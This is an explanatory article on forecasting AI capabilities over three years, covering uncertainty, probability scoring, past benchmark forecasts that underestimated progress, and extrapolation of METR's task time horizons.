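# Forecasting AI capability over three years, and how experts have handled uncertain estimates of catastrophe

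## What a three-year forecast of AI has to predict

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date, and what will follow from it. For example, someone in December 2026 might ask whether, by the end of December 2029, AI agents (programs that work through a long task with little supervision) will have shut down a large hospital network for at least a week in a cyberattack.

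The answer depends on four steps, each of which requires the one before. First, AI developers need the inputs, which are computing power, better algorithms and the money to pay for both. Second, those inputs have to produce a capability, which proper testing would show as a system breaking into a defended network and finding its way around unaided. Third, criminals have to get hold of the system and use it to attack hospitals. Fourth, the attacks have to cause harm, which depends as much on the hospitals' backups as on the AI.

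*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, similarly separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and mentions inputs as a possible fourth target. Much of the disagreement about AI is between people forecasting different targets. For example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

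### How an error travels along the chain

Inputs are the easiest part of the forecast to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. That growth depends on investors and will slow if revenue disappoints them. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion.

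A wrong estimate of future computing power makes the capability forecast wrong too, and possibly also the forecast of progress in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI capability as a product of computing power and algorithms, and assumes that spending on computing also contributes to the research that improves the algorithms.

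A forecast could get the inputs right and still get capability wrong. Developers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage. Kaplan (2026) concedes this drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he shares the loss curve of his own company, Anthropic.

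There is little public data linking inputs to capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembled records on 62 AI systems, but only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Anyone who draws a curve from computing power to time horizon must therefore rely on those seven points or fill the gaps with assumptions.

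The lag between capability and use varies widely. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, whereas productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after adoption. Bengio and colleagues say that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. The lag may be short for the hospital question, because criminals don't need a regulator's approval.

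AI use can lead to harm in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse (people deliberately do damage with AI), misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risks (damage that emerges as AI spreads through society, such as mass unemployment). The hospital attack is misuse, so a forecaster has to predict what criminals will do. A misaligned system could do damage even if no user meant harm, and mass unemployment would require AI use on an enormous scale.

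Small errors build up along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an 80% chance that inputs grow as expected, 70% that the capability appears if they do, 60% that criminals use it if it exists, and 30% that a week-long shutdown follows if they use it. The last three figures are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some other event happens. Multiplied together, the four figures come to about 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each one doubles the result to about 20%, and few people could justify choosing one set of figures over the other. The product also leaves out other routes to the shutdown. Better algorithms might deliver the capability even if spending stalls, and a forecaster who forgets this will give too low an estimate.

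### Why three years is an awkward distance

A forecast for next spring mostly concerns systems that developers are already building, but a three-year forecast has to cover several generations of models, some trained by methods that nobody has yet tried at scale. Sarma and colleagues recount that late in 2025, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days, and each briefly topped the rankings before the next overtook it.

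The same source gives an example from a three-year period. MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them over time. It tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert level of around 90%. The leading models' scores were soon so similar that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. Newer tests have not solved this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

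The rate of progress can also change within the forecast period. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a measured quantity grows, and the past three years contain at least two candidates. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster in December 2023 who measured the existing trends perfectly could still have missed both changes.

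Many decisions still require looking that far ahead. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a company that wants its chips in 2029 has to commit the money about now. Safety plans also have to look years ahead when the precautions take years to prepare. Laws stay in force while the technology changes, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, shows how quickly a forecast implicit in a legal definition can become outdated. The law identifies powerful models by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. He warned that the threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic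 had backed the law, and now recommends a threshold ten times lower.

### Chance, doubtful numbers and doubtful models

A forecaster can be unsure in three ways, and more information helps with each of them differently.

The simplest kind of uncertainty is chance within a known model. Suppose we knew that a week-long hospital shutdown had a 10% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in other years. The chance of at least one in three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The forecaster would fully understand the process but still not know whether a shutdown would happen, like someone about to roll a fair die.

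In practice nobody knows that the figure is 10%. It might be 20%, which would raise the three-year chance to 49%. Such doubt about the model's numbers compounds over three years. One example is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that put it at threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold. After three years, a twofold rate multiplies efficiency by 8 and a sixfold rate by 216. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16–60 times a year, which would compound to between about 4,000 and 216,000. The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure covers initial training from 2012 to 2023, while the MIRI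 figure covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training.

A forecaster can also doubt whether the model is right, and measuring its numbers better does not remove that doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens over time, to four measures of capability, and compares them by how well they predict data withheld from the fit. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration but the fourth does not, and a forecaster has to decide how to interpret that exception.

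Forecasters face the same kind of choice with OpenAI's loss figures. On the scale that Cotra and Denain use, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. Over three years, loss would fall by 0.47 at the new rate but only 0.07 at the old one. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI fixed earlier problems with pretraining and so gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the faster decline comes from a backlog of improvements and may not last. Another year of data might show whether it will, but a more exact estimate of the slope would not.

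The choice of model can also change what a government should do. METR attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accounts for the extra computing power a company would buy to keep faster researchers supplied, and attributes less than 50% of the speed-up to AI. The lower share strengthens the case for rules that limit computing power for research. An error range calculated from a single curve omits model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong.

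### Stating a probability and scoring it

Forecasters treat a 70% chance of an event in December 2029 as a degree of belief, not a frequency, because that month will happen only once. Someone with that belief would be equally content with a bet that pays a prize if the event happens and a bet that pays the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls, 70 of them red, is red.

A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened among comparable past cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. For the hospital question, they might be all cyberattacks on hospitals, which are numerous, or only those that AI agents carried out, which are far fewer, and the choice could lead to very different estimates.

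Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones. Good calibration also doesn't prove insight, because a forecaster can achieve it by always giving the correct base rate, without identifying which cases are unusual.

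The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

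| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The bolder forecaster scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it does not. If the right probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 95% will score better than one who says 70% on seven questions out of ten, but will have a worse average Brier score, 0.27 against 0.21.

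A single outcome cannot prove a probability forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. A 70% forecast, for example, implies a 30% chance that the event won't happen. But if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, people have good reason to suspect the forecaster's method. Scoring many forecasts helps, but only to the extent that the questions are independent. If twenty questions all depend on whether AI progress speeds up, scoring them provides little more evidence than scoring one.

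### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a degree of belief given new evidence. A forecaster compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, then shifts toward whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the claim that by December 2029 an AI system will be able to break into a defended hospital network unaided. In 2027 a model passes a demanding hacking test. The forecaster thinks a pass that early had a 60% chance if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. Out of 100 possible futures, the claim is true in 20, and 12 of those include the pass. It is false in the other 80, and 12 of those also include the pass. The claim is true in 12 of the 24 futures that include the pass, so the forecaster's probability rises from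 20% to 50%.

How far the probability moves depends on the ratio of 60 to 15, not on how impressive the test result looks. If the answers had leaked into the model's training data, a common fault in AI benchmarks, a pass would be more likely even in the futures where the forecast is false, perhaps 40% instead of 15%. Then 32 of those 80 futures would include a pass, and the probability would rise only to 12 in 44, or 27%. Two people can therefore see the same result, both update correctly, and reach very different probabilities because they disagree about how much more likely a pass is when the forecast is true.

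The cases cover forecasts of AI capability, feared harms from AI, earlier alarms about other technologies, and ways of stating and revising the probability of a catastrophe.

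## AI forecasts made in 2022 and scored in 2025

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including several about AI benchmarks, so the tournament is a direct test of forecasts made about three years ahead. The participants already had a warning from a smaller contest, begun in 2021, in which forecasters were underestimating AI.

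### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, launched that contest in August 2021 with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One was MMLU and another was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The other two tested computer vision, one with short videos and the other with images altered to fool the system.

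Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. The forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. AI did somewhat better than they expected on the videos and somewhat worse on the altered images.

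Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which made some look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50% by 2026.

Luck affected how bad the forecasters looked. Google announced the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. If Google had announced it a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic.

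Some forecasters had adjusted by the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had made in July 2022, near the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put almost no probability near the true MMLU score.

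### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

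The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a benchmark of questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Participants had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

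| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The percentages in the table are easiest to understand as the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. The chance of any exact benchmark score is tiny, so a useful probability has to cover a range. Suppose a forecaster's median for a benchmark is 70%, with a 5% chance of a score of 90% or higher. If the best system then scores exactly 90%, the forecaster gave a 5% chance to a result at least that good. For the Olympiad, the figure is the chance of a gold by the date it happened.

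Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have some low percentages in such a table, but over many independent questions the percentages would average about 50%, because results would land above the forecaster's median as often as below it. The experts were close to 50% on QuALITY and well below it on the other questions.

The superforecasters' 9.7% is more damning if the four results were independent. In that case, their probabilities implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who was wrong about language models would probably be wrong every time. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, their joint chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Careful people are sometimes surprised by events that unlikely, though it still reflects poorly on their forecasts.

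The superforecasters' errors came partly from not knowing the latest results. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

The same forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Always trusting the group that expected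 faster progress would therefore have been a poor rule across the tournament.

Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI benchmarks.

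The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend. A median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It cannot help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI. Accuracy scores had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so they did not help settle the tournament's larger disagreements.

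### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people took part. They were mostly junior, and they expected a lot from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
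|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

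Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, for fear of drawing scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The figures are annualised, meaning that they scale up recent sales to a full year. The survey's starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct starting value, the forecast would have been too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

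The forecasters also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high". They gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. So people who were unusually bullish about AI predicted benchmarks well over one year but had mixed success predicting events outside the laboratory. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is a lack of good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

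### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more ambitious project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers pay them $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. They set out in advance how they will decide each question.

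For many questions, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. This lets the organisers separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts.

People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The organisers adjusted the weights to correct for this, and the main results barely changed.

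Several of the panel's forecasts already have outcomes to set beside them.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
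| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026; formal validation could take several years |

The FrontierMath forecast dates from mid-2025, when the best score was 19%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. The September 2026 score comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scores forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He was more optimistic than most panellists, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was only 32%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because the test has changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the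 problems. If an answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so the older scores may have been too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that panellists made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was below the experts' median, but most of the growth they expected had happened with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

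The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. Panellists made those forecasts in November and December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 median soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three, so the advance was smaller than the rise from one to five suggests.

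In the spring 2026 survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. On a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The surprise in mathematics

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

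Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of this kind was about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution less than two years after the survey. The median does not show how likely they thought a solution by 2026 was, so the survey alone is not enough to judge their calibration. In an earlier survey, from mid-2022, AI Impacts asked machine learning experts about milestones such as writing a high school history essay. According to Grey and Segerie, the experts expected these to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved them within months.

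A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance of success by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on its August and September 2025 survey, summarises their written explanations. Those who gave high chances cited the Olympiad gold and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Those who gave low chances replied that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career and probably needs new concepts.

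Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize rules more than expectations about AI's mathematical ability. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and many panellists thought that this made 2027 or even 2030 nearly impossible. A panellist could have expected AI to find a proof in 2026 and still answered 5%, so the median may understate the capability that panellists expected.

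Evidence from early 2026 did not help much either. In February, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) described a challenge in which experts gave AI ten problems to solve in a week, and concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In June, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had got six or seven of a second set of ten basically right.

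Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He says he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Many of the panel's sceptics also expected such a gap.

### Why the forecasts were too low

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Hypermind displayed the current scores beside its questions, and a participant in both early contests suspected that this lowered less informed forecasters' predictions. The AI Digest's outdated revenue figure may have had the same effect. But the AI Digest forecasters also saw the current benchmark scores, yet they predicted large gains and were mostly right. Anchoring probably has the most effect on people who have no other basis for an estimate.

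Another explanation is that people misread how benchmark scores rise. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) grow eightfold every year. Starting from 2%, its score would be 14% after one year, 57% after two and 91% after three. A forecaster who saw the first year's gain of 12 points and drew a straight line would expect 26% after two years and 38% after three. Todd says he made this kind of mistake because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

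Knowing that benchmark scores follow S-curves does not prevent forecasting errors. Some AI Digest respondents argued that SWE-bench was on the steep part of its curve and would soon approach its ceiling, and the median forecast ended up seven points too high. For FrontierMath, a projection based on an S-curve would have been too low. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, roughly doubling the odds of a correct answer. Projecting the same growth in the odds would have given about 55% by September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. Part of that gap may come from the corrected problems, but much of it looks like a real acceleration.

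That fits Todd's main explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress continued at the new rate or faster. Predicting a return to the old trend is usually sensible, and assuming no change did well in the 2022 tournament. But Todd's explanation cannot account for the earliest misses, because Minerva's jump on MATH came two years before the speed-up.

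A sceptic could reply that this evidence comes from a few closely related questions, chosen because they were hard for AI. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, so scores have much more room to rise than to fall, but forecasters knew the starting scores and could allow for this. A better objection is that a question about when AI will win an Olympiad gold can resolve early only if AI wins early. Had AI failed in 2025, the question would still be open and would not have counted in the forecasters' favour. The panel's misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problem may also reflect a single surprise about AI and mathematics.

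The objection weakens the case for any fixed correction, such as doubling every forecast. But different groups made the same kind of error in 2021, 2022 and 2025, on tests that AI systems passed by different methods. This repeated error is a good reason to give very high benchmark scores more probability than most forecasters have given them. It is a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of AI's effects. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

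The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

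## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019 and has no upper limit, so a forecaster can project it three years ahead with a single formula. Projecting a percentage score on a benchmark also requires guessing where the curve will flatten, because the score cannot exceed 100%. For the time horizon, the main judgement is which past years to project from, and that choice can change the forecast a hundredfold.

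### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks from those fields as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

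AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. Software marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent scored well by exploiting a flaw in the task.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is exactly 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%. Suppose H is four hours and b is 1. The agent would then succeed on 33% of eight-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, which makes its 80% horizon one hour. LEAP's panellists forecast the 80% horizon, but the projections below use the 50% one.

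The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and to fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the starting horizon, t is now the number of days since the start, and d is the doubling time in days. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. For models from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR does not use an S-curve for the trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve is very little help in predicting where it will level off.

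People often misread the result. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much faster. The tasks are also narrower than what an employee might do in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have no background in the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

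### Three years from Claude Opus 4.5

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. It also estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days when the line was fitted to models since 2019, every 130.8 days for models since 2023, and every 88.6 days for models since 2024.

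Three years is 1,095 days. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, that allows 5.57 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 48. Opus 4.5 started at 5.33 hours, so the projection for November 2028, three years after its release, is about 250 hours. The same calculation with the other doubling times, and with both ends of the error range, gives the following:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 170 minutes | From 320 minutes | From 729 minutes |
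|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 130 hours | 250 hours | 580 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 940 hours | 1,800 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 15,000 hours | 28,000 hours | 64,000 hours |

Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the projections in the middle column range from about six weeks of work to 14 years. Uncertainty about the starting point changes each projection by a factor of 4.3, while the choice of doubling time changes it by a factor of 110 because its effect compounds over three years. At the middle doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 4.3, the whole error range for Opus 4.5, in only about nine months.

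The forecast would still be uncertain even if everyone agreed on which years of data to use. METR's error range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which by itself gives task lengths from about 600 to 6,400 hours after three years.

Forecasters must choose which years of data to use, because the formula doesn't determine this. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning permanently raised the rate of progress in 2024 has a reason to choose the shortest doubling time. A forecaster would expect growth to slow again if they thought most of the benefit came from developers quickly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. The longest record has the most data, but much of it comes from systems built quite differently from today's.

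### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. She started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. She then added a little in case growth had sped up.

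She withdrew the forecast within weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours. That was already half of what she had forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

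Cotra calculated that the doubling time since 2024 in METR's original paper would have given her a forecast of 43 hours, and that the growth during 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that she would have done better to extend only the previous year's trend. But 54 hours is still only about half of her new guess, so a different slope doesn't fully explain the revision.

The new horizon was weak evidence on its own, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For a model released 75 days after Opus 4.5, the three doubling times in the table predict horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours, all well inside that interval. METR also found an error in its modelling after first publishing an estimate of 14.5 hours. Cotra gave more weight to what the agents had done. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved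 14 at least once in six attempts. Outside those tests, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, projects that would each take a person weeks or months.

### What happens when models pass nearly everything

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. A test measures the 50% point precisely when a model passes most tasks slightly shorter than that point and fails most tasks slightly longer. Once a model passes nearly everything, the point lies near or beyond the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures, some of which might come from faulty tasks.

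This loss of precision is easy to miss on an ordinary benchmark. A score of 97% has a smaller margin of error than a score of 50%, but a model that has just mastered the material and a model far beyond it could both score 97%. The error range of a time horizon widens as precision falls, which Cotra considers an advantage of the measure.

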